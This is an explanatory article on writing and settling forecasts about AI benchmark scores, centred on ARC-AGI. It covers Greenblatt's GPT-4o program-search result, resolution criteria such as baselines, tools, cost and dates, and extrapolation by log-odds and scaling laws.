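# Forecasting AI Benchmark Results: Fine-Tuning Teams, Next-Generation Models and Cost per Problem

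## What a benchmark forecast is, and five made about ARC-AGI in June 2024

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark forecast predicts the score a system will reach on those problems. The more useful forecasts also specify a date, the effort allowed and the price of running the system, and state the forecaster's confidence as a number.

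In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published five forecasts about ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. He had just spent about six days getting GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, to solve half of a sample of the puzzles. His forecasts concern how much that result would improve with more effort or a better model.

### Scores and the work behind them

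Most benchmarks divide their problems into several sets. Developers practise on a training set. A public set is posted online with its answers, so a model may have been trained on them. The organisers keep a private set completely secret and show a semi-private set only to the systems they test. A system that has effectively memorised the public answers might score 60% on the public set and 20% on the private one.

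The state of the art is the best score any system has reached on a benchmark by a given date. In early June 2024, the commonly cited figure for ARC-AGI-1 was 34%, scored on the private set. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same problems under stated rules, such as the average of a hundred paid online workers who each get three tries.

The two main ways to get a better score from an existing model are fine-tuning and scaffolding. Fine-tuning is further training for a particular task, which changes the model's weights. For example, a developer might train a general chatbot on several thousand solved crosswords. Fine-tuning can also use reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A scaffold is the prompts, tools and code around the model, and it doesn't change the weights. It can be as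 simple as a script that asks the same question ten times and returns the most common answer. Elicitation is the general term for all such work.

Cost per problem is the price of the computing a system uses to attempt one problem. A bill of $10,000 for a set of 400 problems comes to $25 per problem. The figure excludes training and development, so a team could spend millions preparing a system that costs a few cents per problem to run.

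### Ways of stating a forecast

The simplest forecast gives the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as "there is a 40% chance that some system scores above 70% on this benchmark by the end of next year." A forecaster can also give a distribution over possible scores, usually summarized by figures such as a median of 62% and a 90% credible interval from 45% to 80%, meaning that the forecaster sees a 90% chance of the score falling in that range. Yes-or-no forecasts for the same benchmark at different thresholds also describe part of a distribution. For example, someone who gives a 70% chance to a score above 60% and a 35% chance to a score above 85% has also given a 35% chance to a score between the two.

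A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition comes true. An example is "If the sponsor gives the team $1 million, the team has a 60% chance of passing the record." If the sponsor doesn't give the team the money, the forecast is void and counts as neither right nor wrong.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70%, for example, if about seven in ten of the events they gave a 70% chance occurred. A single event is little evidence of calibration, because something with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten.

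### The puzzles, and Chollet's case against language models

François Chollet introduced the benchmark as ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). It was renamed ARC-AGI in 2024, and the "1" in ARC-AGI-1 distinguishes it from its successors. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, choosing the output grid's height and width as well as the colour of each cell. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 and use up to ten colours.

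In one of Chollet's examples, a diagonal line runs towards a red obstacle, and in the output the line continues until it touches the obstacle and rebounds. In another, the solver must count several kinds of object and pick the most common one. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Chollet allowed three attempts at each test grid, and a system's score is the share of puzzles it solves completely.

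Chollet wrote 1,000 puzzles: 400 for the training set, 400 for the public evaluation set (which Greenblatt calls the "test set") and 200 for the private set. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world. They rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic notions people have from early childhood: objects hold together, small collections have a number, shapes can be symmetrical or lie inside one another. He reported that at least one of three high-IQ testers had solved each puzzle.

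In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a competition offering $500,000 for a system that scored 85% on 100 of the private puzzles, within 12 hours of computing and without internet access. On the day of the launch the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, asked why the following year's largest language model would not simply solve the puzzles.

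Chollet answered that a language model is a very large memory that can interpolate between the things it has stored. These include many small solution procedures, and the model answers a question by retrieving one that fits. That is enough for school mathematics, where a new question is usually an old template with different numbers. An ARC puzzle matches no template, so the solver has to assemble a new procedure on the spot. Chollet thought that models in ordinary use could not do this because their weights stay frozen while they answer.

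As evidence, he pointed to MindsAI, the record-holding team led by Jack Cole. The team trained its model on huge numbers of generated ARC-like puzzles, then fine-tuned it again for each test puzzle on that puzzle's own examples. Without this last step, according to Chollet, the approach scored about 1 or 2%.

Patel suggested a more mundane explanation. The puzzles reached the models as strings of digits, which a person would also struggle with, so perhaps the models could not read the grids properly, and models built to handle images would do much better. Chollet doubted this. He argued that the grids are small and easy to write out as a sequence, and that a model fine-tuned on some of the puzzles does well on slight variations of them, which would be odd if it could not read the input. But he granted that this was an empirical question, and two of Greenblatt's forecasts depend on the answer.

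Chollet also made a forecast of sorts in the interview, saying he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year. That is a sensible thing to say in conversation, but it could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, so nobody can score it properly.

### How GPT-4o got to 50%

Greenblatt described his method in a blog post, *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. His central choice was to have GPT-4o write Python programs that transform the grids instead of having it draw the answer. He could run each program on the example inputs, whose outputs are known, and discard any that got an example wrong, whereas a drawn answer can't be checked without knowing the solution.

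The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the procedure in detail in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. The procedure began with a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), roughly the length of a 50-page thesis. The prompt showed each grid as an image and in several text versions, and listed the differences between grids. It also contained worked examples, which Greenblatt wrote by hand, of how to reason from a puzzle to a rule and from the rule to code. With this prompt, GPT-4o produced about 5,000 programs for each puzzle.

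The method could work even though most of the programs were wrong, because it tried so many. If each program had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, independently of the others, a single try would almost always fail, but 5,000 tries would include at least one correct program more than 99% of the time, since 1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993. On some real puzzles, though, the model's chance is practically zero however often it tries, and Greenblatt found that extra samples brought steadily smaller gains.

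The next step was to revise programs that had nearly worked. The code picked the 12 most promising and showed GPT-4o how each one's output on the examples differed from the correct output. GPT-4o wrote about 3,000 revised versions, which brought the total to some 8,000 programs per puzzle. Programs that reproduce all the examples can still give different answers for the new grid, so the code used the three most common answers from those programs as its three attempts.

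All of this was scaffolding around GPT-4o, which Greenblatt could not fine-tune at the time. Much of his effort went into prompts and into representing the grids in a form that the model could process despite its weak vision.

The method looks much like one Chollet had sketched himself. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he imagined a solver that would generate candidate programs in a purpose-built language, select the best, and submit the outputs of the top three. Greenblatt used Python as the language and GPT-4o as the generator. The result is therefore hard to read as a plain refutation of Chollet, who had said in June that program search was the more promising route. Greenblatt did think it counted against one part of the argument. If good performance on these puzzles requires learning on the spot, and a system built on GPT-4o performs fairly well, then the model is probably learning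 something from the examples in its prompt, even though its weights are frozen.

### How much the 50% was worth

To save money, Greenblatt ran the method on 100 puzzles chosen at random from the 400 in the public set. The standard error of a 50% score on 100 puzzles is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so the score on all 400 could easily have been 42% or 58%. Greenblatt reported this error and warned that his results might be slightly too optimistic. The method scored 71% on a sample of 100 training puzzles, which are easier.

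The AI researcher Buck Shlegeris announced the result on X as a jump from the previous record of 34%, but the comparison was flawed because, as Cole replied, the 34% came from the private set. Mitchell explained that Greenblatt could not enter the competition because his method needed an internet connection to reach GPT-4o and ran for more than 12 hours. Greenblatt estimated that it also used about a thousand times as much computing per puzzle as Cole's.

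Whether the difference between the sets mattered was something that the organisers could test, and they did. For ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, they ran several systems on the public set and on a new semi-private set:

| System | Public set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's method with GPT-4o | 42% | 43% |
| Winner of the 2020 ARC competition | 39% | 17% |
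| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain prompt | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 9% | 5% |

Cole's objection was sound in general. The 2020 winner scored less than half as much on the unpublished puzzles as on the public ones. ARC Prize concluded that the public set was probably easier than the private one, though it could not tell whether leaked answers, overfitting, small samples or easier puzzles caused the difference in scores. Greenblatt's method scored no lower on the unpublished puzzles, which is decent evidence that it did not depend on GPT-4o having seen the answers.

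The verified run scored 42% on the public set rather than 50%. Luck in the original sample could explain the gap, and so could a smaller search. The leaderboard had a $10,000 cost limit, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the verified run used 2,048 programs per puzzle, about a quarter of the original number. For most purposes, 43% on the semi-private set is the better figure to remember.

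The same table shows that both the scaffold and the model mattered. The scaffold took GPT-4o from 5% to 43% on the semi-private puzzles, and under the same plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o. Some readers held that the intelligence in the system was Greenblatt's and that GPT-4o only filled in the blanks. Greenblatt replied that his scaffold would get almost nothing out of models like GPT-2 or GPT-3, which can hardly write code. The disagreement matters for forecasting because anyone who expects a better model to raise the score has to believe that the model is a large part of what limits it.

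Mitchell instead compared the method to a chess computer, which searches vast numbers of moves where a good human player recognises the position, and she doubted that the system was doing any abstraction at all. She may well be right, which would affect what we could infer about intelligence from a high ARC score. Greenblatt himself thought the benchmark a poor measure of progress towards transformative AI, since heavy elicitation could raise the score without helping on more realistic tasks. But Mitchell's doubt matters little for predicting the score, unless the forecast rules out brute-force methods.

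### The five forecasts

Greenblatt's post included these probabilities:

1. **70%**: a team of three top machine-learning engineers, with access to fine-tune GPT-4o, $10 million of computing and one year, could use GPT-4o to beat the typical performance of crowd workers on the public test set, at a running cost below $100 per problem.
2. **35%**: under the same conditions, the team would reach 85% on that set.
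3. **60%**: if a next-generation model (GPT-5, say) were much better at basic visual understanding, Greenblatt's own method applied to that model would beat typical crowd workers.
4. **30%**: under the same conditions as in forecast 3, the method would reach 85%.
5. **80%**: next-generation models that handle images as well as text will substantially advance the state of the art on ARC-AGI.

The two fine-tuning forecasts keep the model fixed and estimate what money, time and training access would add. Their price limit is separate from the development budget. At just under $100 per problem, a run over all 400 public puzzles could cost almost $40,000 on top of the $10 million. The two forecasts about Greenblatt's method instead keep the scaffold fixed and assume a better model. Both are conditional on that model having good vision, and to that extent they are in line with Patel's suspicion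 that poor vision was holding the models back. Only the 80% forecast leaves the method open and has no condition.

If the crowd workers' level is below 85%, any system that reaches 85% has also beaten the crowd workers. Greenblatt's forecasts then imply two conditional probabilities that he did not state. If the fine-tuning team beats the crowd workers, its chance of also reaching 85% is 35/70, or one half. If his own method on a better model beats them, the chance is 30/60, also one half. He apparently thought that improving from typical human performance to the prize threshold would be about equally hard with either approach.

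In June 2024 it was unclear how well crowd workers could do on ARC-AGI. The usual figure was 84%, from a study in which a New York University team gave forty puzzles from the easier training set to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Mitchell knew of no test of ordinary people on the harder evaluation puzzles and thought they would likely score below 84% on those. Two of the five forecasts therefore used a threshold that nobody had yet measured.

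## Writing a question that can be settled

Greenblatt's first forecast left open the crowd workers' score, the number of answers the system could submit for each puzzle, who would have to confirm the result, and what would happen if nobody assembled the team. Resolution criteria are the written rules for settling a forecasting question. For a benchmark, they need to cover nine things that have all caused trouble in real forecasts: the problem set, the number of attempts, the human baseline, the tools, the eligible systems, the cost, the date, the source of the score and any condition that might never come true.

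### Problems and attempts

The earlier record of 34% came from the private set and allowed two attempts per puzzle, while Greenblatt's 50% came from the public set and allowed three. Commenters on *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* pointed out that the older system had scored slightly higher than Greenblatt's on the public set, with 52% or, by one account, 54% with three attempts. Greenblatt replied that he wouldn't have claimed a record if he had known this, although he thought it fairly likely that the older system had overfitted to the public puzzles and his had not.

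A question can guard against overfitting by requiring similar scores on published and unpublished problems. For example, ARC Prize's testing policy for outside submissions allows a gap between the public and semi-private sets of up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2, and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3.

The problems behind a benchmark's name can also change. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress over the coming year. In one question, they predicted the best score on "the original 7" tasks of RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the score used to settle the question covered only five of the seven. The survey defined its question about the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench more carefully, limiting it to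 the 40 tasks published in August 2024 regardless of any later changes by the benchmark's maintainers.

Greenblatt's method scored 50% with three answers per puzzle and 48% with two, so the number of attempts allowed made little difference to it. Whether the system or the grader picks the best answer matters much more. Greenblatt's system had to choose its three answers without seeing the solution. In a "best of five" score, often written pass@5, the grader checks five answers against the solution and counts a success if any is right.

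This distinction decided whether one of the best-known results of late 2024 counted. OpenAI reported that o3, its new reasoning model, had solved 71.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems graded automatically by unit tests. Binksmith and colleagues rejected the score, which was the best of five attempts, because working engineers generally can't run the hidden tests to find out which of five fixes works. The highest score the group accepted at the time was 62%. Epoch AI, however, lists 71.7% as the level after o3's announcement. Among people answering the same question, some extrapolated from about 72%, while others seem to have used an older record of 55%, about 17 points lower.

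### Whose score counts as human

The usual human figure comes from *Fast and flexible* (2021), a study of forty puzzles by Johnson, Vong and colleagues. It reported that the average participant solved 80% of them, but later work cites 83.8% accuracy from the same study, and Greenblatt wrote 85%. He knew the puzzles came from the easier training set, and guessed that typical crowd workers would score around 70% on the public test set.

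LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) published a proper measurement, *H-ARC*, three months after that post. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave most of them five puzzles each, chosen at random from either the 400 training puzzles or the 400 public evaluation puzzles. About ten people tried each evaluation puzzle. Participants earned $10, plus a possible $1 bonus, and had no time limit on individual puzzles. They had three attempts at each puzzle and were told after each attempt whether their answer was right.

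| Human result | Training set | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Average, one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average, two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average, three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles that at least one person solved | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The 64.2% average is uncertain because 242 of the 946 people working on evaluation puzzles left before finishing. Counting every puzzle they skipped as failed lowers the average to 55.9%, and counting every one as solved raises it to 68.9%. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic. Greenblatt's guess of 70% was slightly too high even against the 68.9% upper bound.

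If a fine-tuned GPT-4o had scored 67%, it would have beaten the measured average for crowd workers but fallen short of both figures people were using for them in June 2024. The choice of figure also changes the effort required. Greenblatt estimated that his existing method would need about two million programs per puzzle to reach 70%. By his figures, doubling the number of programs adds about 2.4 points to the final score, so reaching 64% should take about a fifth as many.

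In the bottom row of the table, the standard is the best of about ten people on each puzzle. A system would need 98.8% to match that, so one scoring 90% would still be below human level. The same ambiguity came up with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, eight teams of strong mathematics students and subject experts spent four and a half hours on 23 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but not the combined score of all the teams, so whether "AI beats humans at FrontierMath" was true depended on which standard the writer meant.

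Greenblatt's two forecasts of 85% avoid this problem because they give a number and don't depend on how it compares with human performance. If a forecaster wants a human comparison, the question should specify the study, the group, the number of attempts and the average.

### Tools and systems

MATH is a benchmark of competition mathematics problems that its creators meant people and models to solve without a calculator. In *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a version of GPT-4 that could write Python, run it and react to the output. Plain GPT-4 scored 42.2% and the version with code scored 69.7%, which rose to 84.3% when the team prompted it to check its answers with more code and took a weighted vote over several solutions. When the prompt allowed code only once per problem, the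 gain over no code was just 6.9 points, so much of the benefit came from running code repeatedly and correcting mistakes.

People then disagreed about whether 84.3% counted as the new record for forecasting purposes. One of the benchmark's creators said it did not, because many mathematics competitions ban calculators and scripts, and the human scores for MATH came from people working without them. A script also lets a solver try a thousand candidate answers to a problem meant to require insight. Others replied that a model and its calculator run on the same hardware, and that a benchmark should measure what AI systems can do with the tools they will have in practice.

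Both positions are reasonable, and a forecasting question can adopt either. The problem was that the creator had announced the rule in a comment, posted in early 2022 under Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. A separate Metaculus question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, asked about the record on particular dates, and nothing in its text excluded code. The damage was limited because the 84.3% result happened to come out in August 2023, after that year's June deadline, which had settled at 69.6%. By the time Barnett's question closed in January 2025, the record was 94.8%, so the older result no longer mattered there. A bet on the same benchmark, *A model/ensemble of models will achieve >90% on the MATH dataset*, avoided the argument by including "using a no-calculator rule"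 in its terms.

The tools rule can matter even more for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize runs models without code execution by default, which would rule out Greenblatt's whole method.

A related choice is whether to count scaffolds at all. In April 2026, the creator of *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* had still not decided, although people were already trading on the question on Manifold, a site where most bets use play money. By then someone had used a simple scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to score about 80% on the public problems. If such a system came first on the official leaderboard, the creator might ignore it, credit Anthropic or resolve the question to "Other". The creator leaned towards counting only fairly plain language models, and worried that otherwise the question would become which lab submitted a scaffold first. One trader objected that nobody could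 define a scaffold objectively. ARC Prize now publishes ARC-AGI-3 results under two test setups, so even a question about a plain model has to specify one of them.

A model's name may not identify it clearly enough either. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* notes that the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested in December, so a question about "o3" could have meant either one.

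### What the run may cost

After publishing his forecasts, Greenblatt opened his own Manifold market, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, with 1 January 2025 as one of its deadlines. The rules excluded systems that looked heavily overfitted and limited cost to roughly the ARC Prize leaderboard's maximum of $10,000 per run, or $25 per puzzle for 400 puzzles.

Less than two weeks before the deadline, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced the results for o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives two scores on the public set, 82.8% for a cheaper run and 91.5% for one that used about 172 times as much compute. The cheaper run was affordable but scored below the required 85%, and the larger run cost far too much to qualify. Greenblatt therefore resolved the market NO, though anyone who had read only its title would have expected YES. One trader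 admitted betting before reading the fine print.

The result was clear, but it could easily have been ambiguous. Greenblatt had warned in the rules that he didn't know how to treat private models without a published price. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the cost of the 82.8% run as $6,677, and ARC Prize later revised that figure to about ten times as much. If that run had scored 86%, it would have been within the cost limit at the December price and over it at the revised one. A cost rule therefore needs to specify a price list and a date as well as an amount.

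The question's spending limit must also match the forecast's. Greenblatt's first forecast allows just under $100 per puzzle, about four times the market's limit, so a run at $60 per puzzle could make the forecast right without settling the market YES.

Some questions base the cost limit on human wages instead of a fixed sum. The 2025 survey counted a system only if its computing cost no more than paying a person to do the same task equally well. This is closer to what many people want to know, but it requires estimating the person's cost as well as the system's. OpenAI had reported a score of more than 25% for o3 on FrontierMath. Binksmith and colleagues entered it as an unconfirmed 24%, their best guess after interpolating between rough costs for o3 and for mathematicians.

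### Dates and sources

A forecasting contest that opened in 2021 asked for the best MATH score as of 30 June 2022, and forecasters predicted 12.7%. On that day Google released results for Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which scored 50.3%, nearly four times the forecast. If Google had waited a day, the answer would have been the earlier record of about 7%, which was below the forecast.

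No rule can remove this kind of luck, so forecasters should allow for it when they choose their ranges, but a rule can prevent arguments about it. Greenblatt's market used the date when someone first reported a method, even if the official submission came much later, and set the cutoff at midnight Pacific time. Under that rule, o3's December results met the deadline, but they would have missed it by months if the rule had required a publicly available model.

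The answer to a question can also depend on whose score is used. In December 2024, OpenAI's Mark Chen said that o3 could score over 25% on FrontierMath. The following April, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released model and found about 10%. *Nobody's Perfect* reports that Epoch suggested OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or different problems, since OpenAI could have tested on an earlier version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch used a later one with 290. The released model was also a less powerful version of o3. Both scores could be correct, but they would give opposite answers to a question with a threshold of 20%.

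Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and had the solutions to all but 50 of them. This isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on them, but it is a good reason to say in advance whether a company's own score is enough to settle the question.

Naming a source to settle a question helps only if the source rules promptly on disputed results. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* relied on AI Digest, the group behind the survey. Traders argued at length over whether to count a 32% score that OpenAI had reported for a smaller model, o3-mini, using Python and an internal scaffold. Epoch's figure was less than half that. One trader thought companies had too much incentive to inflate their results. Another answered that the rules allowed scaffolds and that OpenAI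 hadn't cheated. An earlier version of the market had already resolved using the 32% score, but neither trader could point to a ruling from AI Digest.

Published scores can also be corrected. Epoch AI first gave the best 2025 score on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, as 66.3%, and changed it to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. A question therefore needs a cutoff date for corrections, or a later one could still change the answer.

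### When the condition never comes true

The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in four categories by the end of the year. In April, OpenAI replaced the rating system, dropping persuasion as a category and changing how it tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the questions on these two categories to resolve as ambiguous. According to Epoch AI's account of the final results, the persuasion question had no answer, but the one on weapons risks resolved YES. The rules didn't say what to do if the rating system changed, so someone who had given the weapons question a 10% chance ended up with a bad result instead of none.

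Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* had a rule for a similar risk. If the organisers changed the prize's requirements, the market would keep the old ones, which called for 85% on the private set.

Greenblatt's forecasts about a fine-tuning team are harder to settle because they concern what a team *could* do, which nobody can observe unless somebody pays for the team. The usual solution is to make the question conditional and void it if the team never starts. This changes the meaning slightly, because a sponsor is more likely to spend $10 million if early experiments look promising, so the teams that get the money may do better than a typical team would. The forecaster should say whether the probability is for a typical team or for one that gets funded.

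### Greenblatt's first forecast, rewritten

Here is how someone could have worded the 70% forecast in the summer of 2024, before the H-ARC study came out:

*By 31 December 2024, three engineers, each with at least three years' professional experience of training language models, publicly announce that they are starting work on ARC-AGI-1. They have access to fine-tune GPT-4o, including by reinforcement learning, and $10 million of computing. Will their system beat the average crowd worker on the public evaluation set within a year?*

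| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Problem set | All 400 public evaluation puzzles, as posted on 1 June 2024. The team may not train on them, and the system's semi-private score must be within 10 points of its public score. |
| Attempts | Three answers per test grid, with no feedback between them. |
| Human baseline | The three-attempt average from the first public study to test at least 500 crowd workers on the full set. If no such study appears before the final run, 70%. |
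| Tools | The system may write and run code. It may not search the internet or receive human help during the run. |
| Eligible systems | GPT-4o, with or without fine-tuning, is the only trained model. Any scaffold may surround it. |
| Cost | Under $100 per puzzle on average, with every token priced at OpenAI's list price for standard GPT-4o on 1 July 2024. Training and development don't count. |
| Date | The final run ends within 365 days of the announcement, by midnight UTC. |
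| Source | ARC Prize, or another outside organisation that runs the system itself, within 60 days of the final run. Later corrections don't count. |
| Unmet condition | Void if no team starts in time or OpenAI withdraws access. NO if the team gives up or no outside score appears. |

The opening replaces "top" engineers with a record that somebody can check. Three years' experience is a crude substitute, but two honest people would rarely disagree about whether someone has it. Without the public announcement, teams could come forward only after succeeding, and their failures would go unrecorded. Counting a team that gives up as NO also keeps failures in the record.

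The question includes a check against the semi-private set because GPT-4o may have seen the public answers before the team started working with it, and a ban on training wouldn't undo that. The fallback threshold of 70%, which is the forecaster's own guess, allows the question to be settled without a human study. As it turned out, the H-ARC study would have met the rule and set the threshold at 64.2%. The comparison with people is still imperfect because they learned after each attempt whether they were right, and the system would not. Giving the system the same feedback would be fairer but would depart from how ARC Prize normally tests.

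The tools rule permits code because Greenblatt's own method depends on it, and he plainly didn't mean to exclude it. Limiting the trained models to GPT-4o prevents the team from using a stronger model released during the year on the hard puzzles. The cost rule uses GPT-4o API prices, as his original wording did, and fixes the date of those prices so that a price cut can't turn a failure into a success. The 60 days allow time for outside testing without giving the team longer to improve its system.

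Greenblatt would have to re-estimate his original 70% probability for this version of the question. Outside testing and the semi-private check make success harder, but the 64.2% threshold is easier to reach than the 70% threshold he had in mind.

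## Making a first estimate from past scores

A forecaster needs to know roughly where the score would go if progress continued as before, before asking what a better model or a well-funded team could add. Forecasters usually estimate this by plotting record scores against their dates and extending the line. How well this works depends heavily on the scale, because a straight line can extend below 0% or above 100%, where no score is possible.

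### From percentages to log-odds

Benchmark scores usually follow something closer to an S-shaped curve than a straight line. They rise slowly while systems can solve only a few of the problems, quickly once the best systems can solve problems of medium difficulty, and slowly again when only the hardest remain. If the best score on a benchmark rises from 40% to 70% in a year, a straight line through those two scores reaches 100% after another year and an impossible 130% the year after.

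Log-odds turn an S-curve of this kind into a straight line. If p is the score as a fraction, its log-odds are

L = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and the formula for converting back is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 3% has −3.48, and a score of 97% has 3.48. For any value of L, p stays between 0 and 1. Equal steps in L add fewer points near the ends, so going from 50% to 60% takes the same step in L as going from 90% to about 93%. In the example above, the log-odds rise by about 1.25 in the first year. Repeating that gain each year gives 89% after the second year and 97% after the third.

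A steady rise in log-odds means the ratio of solved to unsolved problems grows by the same factor each month. This is a more plausible default than a gain of a fixed number of points per month, but it isn't guaranteed.

### Five scores on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid format of ARC-AGI-1 but has harder puzzles. The table lists the best verified scores for single models, without outside scaffolds, on five dates. The December score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) dates the 85% score to 23 April 2026, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists the latest score under 17 November. Both lines use only the first two scores.

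| Date | Model | Actual score | Straight line through percentages | Straight line through log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | about 3% | used for the fit | used for the fit |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 18.3% | used for the fit | used for the fit |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | 24% | 33% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 37% | 71% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 58% | 97% |

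The log-odds of the first two scores are −3.48 and −1.50, a gain of 1.98 in five months, or about 0.396 a month. April 2026 is six months after October, so the forecast log-odds are −1.50 + 6 × 0.396 = 0.88, or 71%. The line through the percentages rises 3.06 points a month. It gives negative scores for dates before April 2025 and passes 100% around the end of 2027.

The log-odds line was much more accurate on average, with errors of 21, 14 and 2 points compared with 30, 48 and 38. It still predicted December poorly. A forecast of 33%, plus or minus 10 points, would have been badly wrong two months later.

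The small error in the November forecast also makes the method look better than it is. Log-odds actually rose by 0.83 a month between October and December, 0.39 a month from then until April, and only 0.20 a month after that. The line rose too slowly at first and too quickly later, and the two errors partly cancelled. The assumed pace also matters less when scores are near 100%. Any pace between 0.3 and 0.5 a month would have given a forecast of 92% to 99% for November, compared with 57% to 82% for April. The November forecast implied that about 2.5% of the puzzles would remain unsolved, but the actual share was 4.2%.

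A bigger problem is that someone who already knows all five scores can pick a series that makes the method look good. A forecaster in October 2025 had several reasonable series to choose from. In early December, ARC Prize listed 37.6% as the best verified score for a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% for a scaffold built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scaffold raised the model's score from 31% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. The best entry in that year's competition, which allowed far less computing, scored 24% on the private set. A December forecast of 33% looks excellent against the 37.6%, but it was off by 21 points once GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December.

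The method is less accurate on other benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-1, the 2020 competition winner scored 17% on the semi-private set, and Greenblatt's system scored 43%. A log-odds line through those scores gives 47% for December 2024, when an early version of o3 scored 87%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, OpenAI's announcements give 14.6% for December 2025 and 39.6% for April 2026. The log-odds line through those scores gives 78% for September, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98%. An ordinary straight line would have given 71%, so using log-odds helped only a little there.

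A forecaster can limit the problem by first writing down the rule for the series as carefully as a question's resolution criteria, including whether to date each score by the model's release or by the test. Applying the same rule to a few older benchmarks, including ones where it fails, also helps. The three methods below are all meant to improve on a line through a handful of scores by using more data.

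### Predicting scores from training compute

A scaling law is a formula that developers fit to small training runs and then use to predict the result of a large one. Its input is the amount of computing used in training, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations), rather than the date. Scaling laws work well for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Benchmark scores are harder to predict because a model can get steadily better at a problem while its final answer stays wrong.

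David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) was an early attempt to predict scores from training compute. It used BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), report that Owen found compute predicted the combined score but not scores on individual tasks. This makes sense because the oddities of single tasks tend to average out. Forecasts for a narrow benchmark may therefore be less reliable.

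More recent work gets quite small errors under controlled conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a formula fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error below 3 points. The fit left out runs that scored less than 5 points above random guessing because their results were too noisy. How far ahead such a formula can forecast depends on the benchmark. In one test in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts were useful when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The errors grew when the fit included only smaller models.

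If every small model scores zero, their scores show no trend to extrapolate to larger models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the problems easier. The prompt includes either the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden. Even weak models then solve some problems, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints reveal more of the solution. The paper fits a single formula relating scores to model size and hint level, then uses it to predict a large model's score without hints.

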